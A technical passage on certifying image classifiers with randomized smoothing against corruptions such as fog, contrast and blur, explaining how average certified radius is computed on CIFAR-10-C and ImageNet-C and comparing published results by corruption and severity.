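With this method, 82.4% of CIFAR-10 test images and 61.4% of ImageNet test images had correct predictions that no combination of brightness and contrast changes up to 40% could alter. Both figures come from samples of 500 images. When an attacker searched the same range, ordinary networks had an accuracy of 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on ImageNet.

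These results are strong, but they cover a narrow range compared with the corruption benchmarks. A 40% change leaves at least 60% of the contrast, and only one of the ten contrast settings in the two test sets keeps that much, the mildest in CIFAR-10-C. Even for that setting, the guarantee strictly applies only to images whose mean colour is grey, because b is the same for all three colour channels.

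Rotation needs another approach, because rotating an image by 15° twice does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once. Li and colleagues return to pixel noise and ordinary l2 balls. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 set-up), certify a ball around each rotated image, and prove that the image at every angle in between falls inside one of the balls. They need many balls because no single one reaches from the upright image to the one at 30°. For all rotations up to 30° in either direction, they reached a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. The method requires hundreds of certificates for each test image.

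### Corruptions without a formula

Many corruptions in the benchmarks, such as defocus blur and pixelation, have no convenient rule for what happens when they are applied twice. For these, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the corruption. One part of the network (F₁) encodes the corruption's setting θ, another (F₂) encodes the image x, and a third (H) turns the sum of the two into a corrupted image:

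τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

Because the network adds the two codes, a change in the setting shifts a point in the network's hidden layer, much as an attack shifts an image. Two corruptions in a row still do not combine exactly into one. Hao and colleagues handle the mismatch by adding a second source of Gaussian noise, this time in the hidden layer. If the runner-up class takes all the remaining probability, the certified radius is

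R = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / M, where M is the maximum of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

Here σ₁ is the noise level for the setting, σ₂ is the noise level for the hidden layer, and D measures the mismatch. If D is always zero, the formula reduces to the standard R = σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A). A larger mismatch gives a smaller radius.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify any of these. The low figure for defocus blur reflects the model's weakness to the worst blur in the range rather than a loose proof, since an attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 25.5%. The model still labelled 76.8% of the defocus-blurred images in CIFAR-10-C correctly, because those corruptions have fixed strengths and aren't chosen to fool it.

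The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the network's imitation of the corruption. Hao and colleagues prove that if the network's output is always within ε of the truly corrupted image, the true radius is greater than R(1 − Aε), where A is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. This condition is hard to verify because testing on sample images can only estimate the network's largest error. The paper's introduction uses snow as its example, but the certified results do not include snow, frost or fog.

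### Learning the corruptions from examples

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) use pairs of clean and corrupted images instead of settings. They train a conditional variational autoencoder on these pairs. This network encodes the corruption in each pair as a list of about 500 numbers, called the latent vector z, and learns to rebuild the corrupted image from z and the clean image. The trained generator g can then corrupt any image x, producing g(z, x). The classifier has to be robust to every g(z, x) for which the norm of z is at most a chosen limit. Smoothing adds noise to z, so the certified radius is a distance between latent vectors.

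They trained the generator on twelve of the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They acknowledge that the dataset was not made for this use. Half of the corrupted images had latent vectors shorter than 3.9, and three quarters had ones shorter than 10.2. At a latent noise level of 3.19, the certified accuracy was 39.4% at radius 3.9 and 0% at radius 10.2, the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous answers could have certified.

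Different corruptions lie at different latent distances, so the radius of a guarantee determines which ones it covers. A latent radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost and snow. The 39.4% is therefore mostly a guarantee against blur and compression, and covers little of the weather corruptions.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter report that the closest generated image differs from the real corrupted one by 0.005 on average. If this is a mean squared error per pixel value, the example they give when defining the measure, then a typical pixel value is off by 0.07 and the two images are about 3.9 apart in l2 distance. This is a small visual difference, but it is large compared with an ordinary certified radius.

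The model's accuracy also depends on which corruptions it was trained on. At the same noise level, its ordinary accuracy was 84.7% on the twelve training corruptions and 65.0% on three it had not seen. A network with standard training scored 68.1% on those three. Lowering the noise level to 0.84 raised the model's accuracy on them to 84.2%, but then nothing could be certified at radius 3.9.

### Guarantees for a shifted dataset

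Instead of certifying images one at a time, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound a model's accuracy over a whole distribution of images. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the images have to move to turn one distribution into the other while keeping their labels. For a corrupted test set, this is at most the mean displacement. Their classifier looks at a single noisy copy of each image, and its accuracy changes by no more than

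ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

when the Wasserstein distance is ε and the noise is Gaussian. The bound allows some images to move much further than others, as happens with real weather. But it runs into the same problem as the Lipschitz bound. At σ = 0.25, a mean displacement of 0.1 could cost up to 16 percentage points of accuracy, and 0.34 could cost up to 50. At 5.5, the possible loss is 100 points.

Kumar and colleagues do much better when they randomize colours instead of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 they certify 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size, using a classifier that picks one colour channel at random. This probably works because their colour shift multiplies each channel by a constant, and rescaling the image cancels that constant if only one channel is left. Rescaling can't cancel fog in the same way, and they leave weather to future work.

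### Why corrupted images still need their own certificates

All of these methods need a formula for the corruption, or examples of it, before they can certify anything. That is reasonable for brightness, which has a simple formula, but much harder for a dirty lens or a snowstorm. Li and colleagues tested their models on the full range of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but reported only ordinary accuracy, which was 67.4% and 21.9% respectively at severity 5.

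The radii are also in different units. A brightness change of 0.4, a latent distance of 3.9 and a pixel distance of 0.5 have no common scale, so averaging them or ranking models by them would be meaningless. Latent distances can't be compared even between two generators, because fog may correspond to a different region of the latent space when a generator is retrained on other images.

More importantly, the methods certify a different property. A certificate for brightness guarantees that brightening a clean image will not change the prediction. The ACR on corrupted images measures how much an attacker can alter an image after it has been corrupted, on average, with the prediction still guaranteed to stay the same. A model could keep its prediction at every brightness level and still be easy to attack on dark images.

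Li and colleagues come closest to covering both corruptions and pixel attacks. On CIFAR-10, they certified 55.2% of images against simultaneous rotations up to 30°, brightness changes up to 20% and a pixel attack of size 0.05. Without the pixel attack, they certified 61.4%. An attack of size 0.05 is small, able to change one pixel value by about 13 steps out of 255, and the test only shows whether an image passes at that size. Measuring how large an attack a model can withstand on a foggy image requires certifying the foggy image itself.

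## How is the average certified radius computed on a corrupted test set?

The evaluator certifies a corrupted image in the same way as a clean one, by running the 2019 procedure of Cohen and colleagues on it and checking the prediction against the label of the original photograph. Sun and colleagues did this with the settings that most papers use on clean images, as did Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*.

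### Certifying one corrupted image

Suppose the image is a foggy ship from CIFAR-10-C and the noise level is σ = 0.25. The procedure is as follows.

1. Load the corrupted image and scale its pixel values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Make 100 noisy copies, classify each with the base classifier, and take the most frequent answer as a guess at the top class.
3. Make 100,000 more copies with fresh noise and count how many get the guessed class.
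4. Turn that count into a lower bound on the top-class probability p_A, using a method that overshoots the true value at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If the bound is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the guessed class and a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound).
6. Compare the class with the label. A wrong class or an abstention counts as a radius of zero.

Papers write n₀ for the first 100 copies, n for the 100,000 (the certification budget) and α for the 0.1%.

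The evaluator adds the smoothing noise after the corruption, so all 100,100 copies show the ship behind the same fog and differ only in their Gaussian noise. If the noise were added first, the strongest CIFAR-10-C fog would shrink it, along with the picture, to 40% of its strength, and the base classifier would see noise of 0.10 instead of 0.25. A blur would average much of the noise away. In either case the radius formula would no longer apply, because it holds only for noise of standard deviation σ around the exact image being certified.

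When the corruption is Gaussian noise, the base classifier has to handle both that noise and the noise added for smoothing. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, the corruption noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, so with smoothing noise of 0.25 the combined standard deviation is √(0.25² + 0.10²), or about 0.27 (ignoring clipping). The radius formula still uses 0.25, because the corruption noise is the same in every noisy copy and so doesn't blur the difference between the image and an attacked version of it.

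Steps 2 and 3 use separate copies to avoid a bias. When two classes are close, the share of the one that gets more answers in a batch often overstates its true probability. Cohen and colleagues found that the base classifier usually assigns most copies to a single class, so 100 copies are enough for a guess. A wrong guess can lose a certificate, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because any class other than the top one has a true probability of at most one half and step 5 will almost always abstain. If the top class has a probability of 0.6 and one rival has the rest, the guess is wrong about 2% of the time, and a wrong guess loses a radius of only about 0.06.

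The lower bound in step 4 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a method from 1934 for estimating a probability from a count. If k of the n copies get the guessed class, the bound is the probability p_low at which a count of k or higher would happen only one time in a thousand:

P(Binomial(n, p_low) ≥ k) = α

Software usually computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to systems that match images by their fingerprints, gives it in this form and still calls the two rounds of sampling standard.

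With 100,000 copies, the bound is only slightly below the observed share of votes. It is 0.796 for 80,000 votes and 0.989 for 99,000 votes. The guessed class needs about 50,490 votes for the bound to exceed one half, so with 50,300 votes the procedure abstains even though the class won a majority.

### From radii to an average

The average certified radius of a test set with m images is

ACR = (1/m) Σ Rᵢcᵢ

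where Rᵢ is the certified radius of image i and cᵢ is 1 if the returned class is correct and 0 otherwise. An abstention has Rᵢ = 0. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses the same definition, although it argues against relying on the measure.

Here are five foggy images, all at σ = 0.25:

| Votes for the guessed class | Correct class? | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Counts as |
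|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | Yes | 0.989 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 80,000 | Yes | 0.796 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50,300 | Yes | 0.498 | None (abstains) | 0 |
| 95,000 | No | 0.948 | 0.41 | 0 |

The radii that count add up to 1.73, so the ACR is 1.73 / 5, or about 0.35. The fifth image contributes zero because its certificate, though valid, is for the wrong class.

Dividing by the three correct images instead of all five would give 0.58. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes ACR as an average over the correctly classified images. That may be loose wording, but the difference is serious on corrupted images, because an average over correct images would go up if a corruption made the classifier fail on all the difficult images and didn't affect the easy ones.

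ACR is also the area under the certified-accuracy curve. If A(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r, then

ACR = ∫ A(r) dr, from r = 0 upwards

An image with a radius of 0.57 counts towards A(r) at every r up to 0.57, so it adds a strip of length 0.57 and height 1/m to the area. In the example, three of the five images count for r up to 0.21, two for r up to 0.57 and one for r up to 0.95. The area is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.38, which is again about 0.35.

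This gives a quick check on published numbers. Jeong and colleagues report certified accuracies for an ordinary smoothed classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25: 76.6% at radius 0, 61.2% at 0.25, 42.2% at 0.5 and 25.1% at 0.75. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.386 up to radius 0.75. The published ACR is 0.424, which leaves 0.038 for radii between 0.75 and the largest possible radius of 0.95. Certified accuracy would have to average about 19% over that range, which is plausible because it starts at 25%.

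### Averaging over severities and corruptions

Each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity has its own ACR, written ACR(c, s) for corruption c at severity s. Jeong and colleagues average over the five severities first and then over the fifteen corruptions:

ACR(c) = [ACR(c, 1) + … + ACR(c, 5)] / 5

mACR = [ACR(c₁) + … + ACR(c₁₅)] / 15

The ACR that papers list for "fog" is therefore usually an average over mild and heavy fog. mACR excludes the clean test set.

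If every combination has the same number of images, the order of averaging makes no difference, and mACR equals the plain average over all the certified images. If the numbers differ, pooling the images gives more weight to the combinations with more of them. For example, if 1,000 certified foggy images are pooled with 100 of each of the other fourteen kinds, fog gets about 42% of the weight instead of one fifteenth.

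An evaluator who certifies only some of the images should use the same photographs for every corruption and for the clean test set, so that the comparison is fair. In each CIFAR-10-C file, photograph i at severity s is entry 10,000(s − 1) + i, with photographs and entries numbered from zero.

Sun and colleagues left out input normalization, a layer that shifts and rescales the pixel values before they reach the rest of the network, because it made certification worse on corrupted data. On ImageNet, leaving it out lowered the ACR somewhat on clean images but raised it on corrupted ones, so two papers that treat the layer differently may get different radii from otherwise similar networks.

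### The largest radius the procedure can return

If all n copies get the same class, the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form. The chance of n unanimous votes is pⁿ when the true probability is p, and setting this equal to α gives p_low = α^(1/n). The largest radius that the procedure can return is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is 0.99993 and R_max is 3.81σ. The certified radius cannot exceed R_max even if the base classifier gives the same answer on every input, in which case the true radius is infinite.

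| Noisy copies (n) | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of copies. Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and increases that radius by about 14%. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, which is a loose rounding of the 218,000 or so that the formula gives.

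Plots of certified accuracy slope down gently and then suddenly drop to zero at the ceiling, because many easy images have unanimous votes and so all get the same maximum radius.

The number of noisy copies, n, also affects comparisons between clean and corrupted images. Suppose the top class gets every vote on a clean image and 99% of the votes on its foggy version. With 100,000 copies, the radii are 3.81σ and 2.29σ, a loss of 40%. With only 1,000 copies, they are 2.46σ and 1.98σ, a loss of 20%. A small n reduces the clean radius more than the foggy one, which makes the corruption look less harmful. Anyone comparing losses between papers should check that the papers used the same n.

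### How much computation this takes

Certifying all 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C takes about 75 billion passes through the base classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, the full set would take about 130 days on one card.

Certification takes far longer on ImageNet, at 110 seconds per image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that at this rate, certifying the 50,000 clean validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. ImageNet-C is 75 times as large, so certifying it would take one GPU about 13 years.

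More recent timings are not dramatically better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that standard sampling takes 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which would cut the time for CIFAR-10-C to 85 days, and over 120 seconds per ImageNet image. Speeds vary a lot with the network, the hardware and the number of copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports 1,636 seconds on one GPU for all 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10, or about 0.8 seconds each. At that speed all of CIFAR-10-C would take about a week, though the run used a modified form of smoothing, so the time isn't directly comparable.

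Researchers therefore certify a subsample:

| Evaluation | Images per corruption and severity | Total | Time on one card at the 2019 speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Jeong and colleagues | 100 | 7,500 | 31 hours |
| CIFAR-10-C, Sun and colleagues | 500 | 37,500 | 6.5 days |
| ImageNet-C, Sun and colleagues | 350 | 26,250 | 33 days |
| CIFAR-10-C in full | 10,000 | 750,000 | 130 days |

These times are for one model at one noise level. A table comparing ten training methods costs ten times as much.

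Subsampling is common on clean images too. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses every 20th image from CIFAR-10 and every 100th from ImageNet, which gives 500 images from each. The choice of images adds sampling error, which is larger with 100 images than with 500. This error matters when two models have similar scores.

Measuring accuracy alone takes much less computation, because the evaluator only has to find the class predicted most often under noise. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure for this. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies and was right on 65% of images, abstaining on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. A researcher with limited computation could therefore measure a smoothed classifier's accuracy on all of CIFAR-10-C and its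 radii on only a small part.

Another way to save time is to use fewer copies for images that don't need 100,000. Park and colleagues tested two such methods on clean CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 10,000 copies. Setting a budget for each image after a small pilot sample used 5,883 copies on average, and stopping sampling early used 7,281. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if n was fixed in advance, so an evaluator who keeps checking the votes and stops when the radius looks good will get too many false certificates, unless the bound is adjusted for the repeated checks.

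### How many of the certificates are false?

For each image, the lower bound has up to a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p_A, which makes the radius too large. Sun and colleagues certified 37,500 CIFAR-10-C images for each model, so up to about 37 of each model's radii may be too large this way, and nobody can tell which ones.

This hardly affects the average. Even if all 37 images were given the maximum radius of 0.95 when the correct radius was zero, the mACR would be too high by only 0.001. Most of the errors would also be tiny. For an image with a true p_A of 0.8, an overstated radius would typically be too large by less than 0.001. Since the formula assumes the worst possible base classifier, the real classifier may well be stable over the overstated radius.

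The chance that a radius is too large matters more to someone who relies on one particular certificate, or on all of them at once. To be 99.9% sure that none of the 37,500 radii is too large, the evaluator can divide α by 37,500. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.58σ.

For certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues prove a correction. Suppose the procedure certifies a share Y/m of the images at radius r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

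[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

With ρ = 0.001, this correction lowers a certified accuracy of 50% to about 49% for 500 images, and by less than 0.2 percentage points for all 37,500 images together. Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their main results because it is so small, and call their figures "approximate certified accuracy". The correction accounts only for the randomness of the noise, not for whether the 500 images are typical of the full test set.

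### When no class wins half the votes

Suppose an image shows a ship in heavy fog, and the base classifier gives 45% of its votes to "ship", 20% to "aeroplane" and the rest to the other eight classes. The smoothed classifier is right, and "ship" leads by enough that a tiny attack could not change its answer. But the standard procedure abstains because "ship" has less than half the votes, so the image adds nothing to the ACR.

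The reason is that the standard formula uses only p_A and assumes the worst about everything else. In this case, the worst is that the other 55% of the votes all belong to one rival class, which would already be beating "ship". The full theorem of Cohen and colleagues also uses the probability of the runner-up class, p_B:

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Substituting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the standard formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With the actual values, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.125 × (−0.126 + 0.842), about 0.09. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler formula because they found that most votes outside the top class go to a single runner-up, so the radius it gives is only slightly smaller. It's less clear that this holds for badly corrupted images, where the base classifier's votes may be spread across many classes.

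To use the runner-up formula with estimated probabilities, the evaluator needs a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for the runner-up, but doesn't know in advance which class the runner-up is. Because of this, it isn't safe to split the error rate between the two bounds, with α/2 for each. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* and point out that earlier work had made this mistake. The safe option is the Bonferroni correction, which bounds every class and gives each an error rate of α divided by the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the error rate for each class is one in a million, which makes all the bounds looser. Unanimous votes from 100,000 copies would then give a radius of 3.64σ instead of 3.81σ.

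Delattre and colleagues reduce this penalty by merging classes. They use the first, small batch of copies to sort the classes into three groups: the top class, the runner-up, and all the others. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, they split classes off from it until the groups are better balanced. Merging is safe because no class can have more votes than the group that contains it. They then draw the main batch and bound each group's probability. In their experiments this usually left three to five groups, so each bound could have an error rate of α/3 to α/5 instead of α/1,000. With four groups, unanimous votes would give a radius of 3.77σ.

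The tests used 500 clean images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the two older methods did well at different radii, the standard bound at small ones and the full Bonferroni correction at large ones. Merging classes kept much of both advantages.

On corrupted images, the runner-up formula would mainly give small positive radii, like the 0.09 above, to images that now count as zero. The ACR would probably rise only a little, and mostly on the corruptions that confuse the classifier most. Even a small rise makes an ACR from one formula a poor comparison for an ACR from the other, and papers do not all use the same formula. *Position* (2025), which questions how much certificates contribute to security, uses the runner-up version to define the radius.

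### Predicting the radius without sampling

Because sampling takes so much computation, Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict its result. They start from a copy of the base classifier and train it on clean images to output the vote shares that the base classifier would give over thousands of noisy copies of each image. One pass through the new network then replaces all the sampling. Preparing the training data also takes computation, but the method saves computation overall after about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with sampling 10,000 copies of each, so it seems well suited to a test set of 750,000 images.

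If the predicted vote share is too high, the radius is too large. An earlier estimator, in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), overestimated the radius for about a fifth of the test images, by around 30% on average. Park and colleagues correct for this with a calibration step. They run the real sampling on some held-out images, measure how far the network's predictions exceed the sampled lower bounds, and choose an offset δ at least as large as most of the excesses. The radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the predicted top-class probability.

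With this correction, the share of images that were classified correctly and had a positive radius was within one percentage point of the share from sampling on all four datasets they tested. But the main comparison allowed both methods a 25% error rate instead of the usual 0.1%, and the guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the images may require recalibration. Fog is such a change, so the guarantee from an offset calibrated on clean images does not cover foggy ones.

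One could recalibrate for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but calibration needs at least 1,000 images per combination to reach an error rate of 0.1%. That makes at least 75,000 images in all, twice as many as Sun and colleagues certified by sampling.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* also uses an approximation, replacing the repeated noisy passes with a simpler model of the class probabilities. This cuts the time to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. Such methods could be useful for a first look at which corruptions do the most damage, but a researcher would need to check their output against full sampling on images with the same corruptions before reporting it as an average certified radius.

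## How far do certified radii fall, and on which corruptions?

A smoothed classifier trained in the usual way loses about a fifth of its average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C and more than half on ImageNet-C. Sun and colleagues presented these figures at a computer vision conference in 2022.

Their baseline has no special protection against corruptions. They trained an ordinary network on clean images with added Gaussian noise, then certified it at the same noise level. They used the 110-layer ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (same-sized images in 100 classes) and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The results come from samples of 500 images per corruption and severity on the CIFAR sets and 350 on ImageNet-C.

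| Training and clean test set | σ | Clean ACR | mACR, original corruptions | Retained | mACR, second set (C-bar) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 79% | 0.314 | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 71% | 0.130 | 55% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 43% | 0.266 | 44% |

The retained fraction is a model's score on corrupted images divided by its score on clean ones. Sun and colleagues write that the loss is about 57% on ImageNet and about 30% on the two CIFAR sets. The 30% figure fits CIFAR-100, where the loss is 29%, but the loss on CIFAR-10 is only 21% by their numbers.

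On clean ImageNet images, the average certified radius of 0.600 covers an attack that changes one pixel value by up to 153 of its 255 steps, compared with 65 steps after corruption.

Certified radii fall more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the image size and the fifteen corruption types are the same. The obvious difference is the number of classes. With a hundred classes, the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image agree less often, even when the original image is clean, so many clean images have small radii that a modest corruption can reduce to zero. ImageNet has a thousand classes, but its corruption settings are also stronger, so the gap between 79% and 43% is partly due to differences between the benchmarks.

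### The fifteen corruptions compared

The averages hide an enormous spread. These are the radii that Sun and colleagues report for the same two models, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: ACR | Retained | ImageNet-C: ACR | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 97% | 0.342 | 57% |
| Shot noise | 0.448 | 97% | 0.324 | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 95% | 0.507 | 85% |
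| Brightness | 0.439 | 95% | 0.419 | 70% |
| Impulse noise | 0.421 | 91% | 0.310 | 52% |
| Pixelation | 0.420 | 91% | 0.440 | 73% |
| Snow | 0.394 | 85% | 0.148 | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 82% | 0.174 | 29% |
| Zoom blur | 0.357 | 77% | 0.201 | 34% |
| Frost | 0.347 | 75% | 0.170 | 28% |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.346 | 75% | 0.227 | 38% |
| Elastic transformation | 0.342 | 74% | 0.325 | 54% |
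| Motion blur | 0.338 | 73% | 0.212 | 35% |
| Fog | 0.187 | 41% | 0.013 | 2% |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 30% | 0.027 | 5% |

Compression barely reduces the certified radius on CIFAR-10-C, while fog and reduced contrast remove well over half of it. These two corruptions account for 41% of the total loss in radius. Without them, the model would retain 85% of its clean average certified radius instead of 79%.

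Fog and contrast are again the worst corruptions by far on ImageNet-C, but unlike on CIFAR-10-C, leaving them out would only raise the retained fraction from 43% to 49%, because most of the other corruptions also shrink the radius a lot. Five of the remaining thirteen leave about a third of the radius or less.

Sun and colleagues certified 1,750 foggy ImageNet-C images, 350 at each severity. The average certified radius was 0.013, about 2% of the clean average, which is close to no guarantee.

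On CIFAR-100-C, fog and reduced contrast again have the lowest percentages retained, at 29% and 21%. JPEG compression and brightness are again near the top, at 88% and 87%.

The middle of the ranking is less consistent across the two test sets. Snow is one of the milder corruptions on CIFAR-10-C but the third worst on ImageNet-C, while elastic transformation ranks as more severe on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. The benchmark settings for the two test sets differ, so the rank of any corruption in the middle of the table may not mean much.

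### Grouping by spatial frequency

Sun and colleagues sort the corruptions by spatial frequency, which is roughly whether they alter fine detail or broad areas of the image. Their high-frequency group has pixelation, JPEG compression and the three kinds of noise. The middle group has elastic transformation and the four blurs, and the low-frequency group has brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

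| Group | Retained on CIFAR-10-C | On CIFAR-100-C | On ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 94% | 87% | 64% |
| Middle | 77% | 70% | 38% |
| Low frequency | 65% | 55% | 26% |

(For the middle group on CIFAR-100-C, the paper's summary gives an ACR of 0.182. The five corruptions in the group average 0.167 in its detailed results, which agrees with the published mACR and gives the 70% above.)

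The retained fraction falls from the first group to the last on all three test sets. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues describe a drop of 35% to 75% on low-frequency corruptions, which matches the averages for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

Brightness is in the low-frequency group, but it reduces the average certified radius by only 5% on CIFAR-10-C, less than pixelation does. Under the other four low-frequency corruptions, the share of the radius retained averages 58% on CIFAR-10-C and 15% on ImageNet-C, so including brightness in the group score makes fog and contrast look milder than they are.

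### How the loss grows with severity

All the figures so far mix mild and strong corruption. Jeong and colleagues report CIFAR-10-C results separately for each severity. Their results include a model trained with Gaussian noise alone at σ = 0.25, which has an ACR of 0.424 on clean images.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen (mACR) | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.342 | 0.319 | 0.298 |
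| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.405 |
| Brightness | 0.421 | 0.413 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.301 |
| Defocus blur | 0.416 | 0.397 | 0.376 | 0.360 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.270 | 0.248 |
| Fog | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Contrast | 0.332 | 0.166 | 0.113 | 0.071 | 0.046 |

On average, the model retains 92% of its score on clean images at severity 1 and 70% at severity 5. The decline is fairly steady, with no sudden drop at any level.

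The loss of certified radius varies widely between corruptions. JPEG compression reduces the radius by less than 5% even at its strongest. Lowering the contrast does most of its damage early. At severity 2, an image keeps half of its original contrast and most people would still recognise it easily, but the certified radius has already fallen by 61%. By severity 5 it has fallen by 89%. Fog has a milder effect at first, but its loss reaches 82%.

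Brightness reduces the certified radius by 29% at severity 5, the strongest setting, though it has little effect on average across severities. The severity 5 figure is more useful than the average when choosing a model for a camera that often faces glare.

Fog leaves 41% of the certified radius on CIFAR-10-C but 2% on ImageNet-C. Stronger fog settings on ImageNet-C seem to explain a good part of this gap, though probably not all of it. The strongest fog on CIFAR-10-C matches the weakest on ImageNet-C and leaves 18% of the radius, while the 2% for ImageNet-C is an average over fog of at least that strength.

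Each average covers only 100 images per corruption and severity, so its sampling error is around 0.03 and small differences mean little. The ACR even rises slightly at one of the higher severities for snow and elastic transformation, which may well be due to chance.

The broad pattern is more reliable because two research groups found it in different training runs. Averaged over all severities, the model that Jeong and colleagues tested retains 81% of its clean score, and the one from Sun and colleagues retains 79%. Contrast is the worst corruption in both papers, and fog is the second worst. For low-frequency corruptions at severity 5, the loss is 55% based on figures from Jeong and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues report 54%.

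### Wrong answers and smaller radii

A corruption can lower the ACR by making the smoothed classifier misclassify more images or by shrinking the certified radius of images it still gets right. Jeong and colleagues also publish the share of images their models classify correctly without abstaining. Dividing the ACR by this share gives the average radius of the correctly classified images.

| Corruption | Correct at severity 1 | Correct at severity 5 | Average radius of correct images, severity 1 | Severity 5 |
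|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 71% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Defocus blur | 69% | 62% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Frost | 71% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Fog | 68% | 31% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Contrast | 66% | 18% | 0.50 | 0.26 |

From severity 1 to severity 5, fog reduces the share of correct answers and the average certified radius of the images still classified correctly about equally, each by more than half. Reduced contrast causes even more mistakes than fog.

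With brightness, accuracy drops by only three percentage points, but the average certified radius of the correctly classified images falls by a quarter. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would conclude that the model handles overexposed images well, and would miss that smaller perturbations can now, on average, fall outside the guarantee.

The last two columns probably understate the shrinkage, because the images that are still certified under heavy fog are likely to be the easy ones, which had larger radii than average before the fog was added.

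Jeong and colleagues certified the full test set of MNIST-C, which applies its own fifteen corruptions to MNIST's handwritten digits. A model trained with Gaussian noise has an ACR of 0.910 on the clean digits and an mACR of 0.629 on the corrupted ones, so it retains 69% of its clean ACR. Fog reduces the ACR most, to 0.116, which is only 13% of the clean value, although the model still classifies 55% of the foggy digits correctly.

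### Corruptions outside the original fifteen

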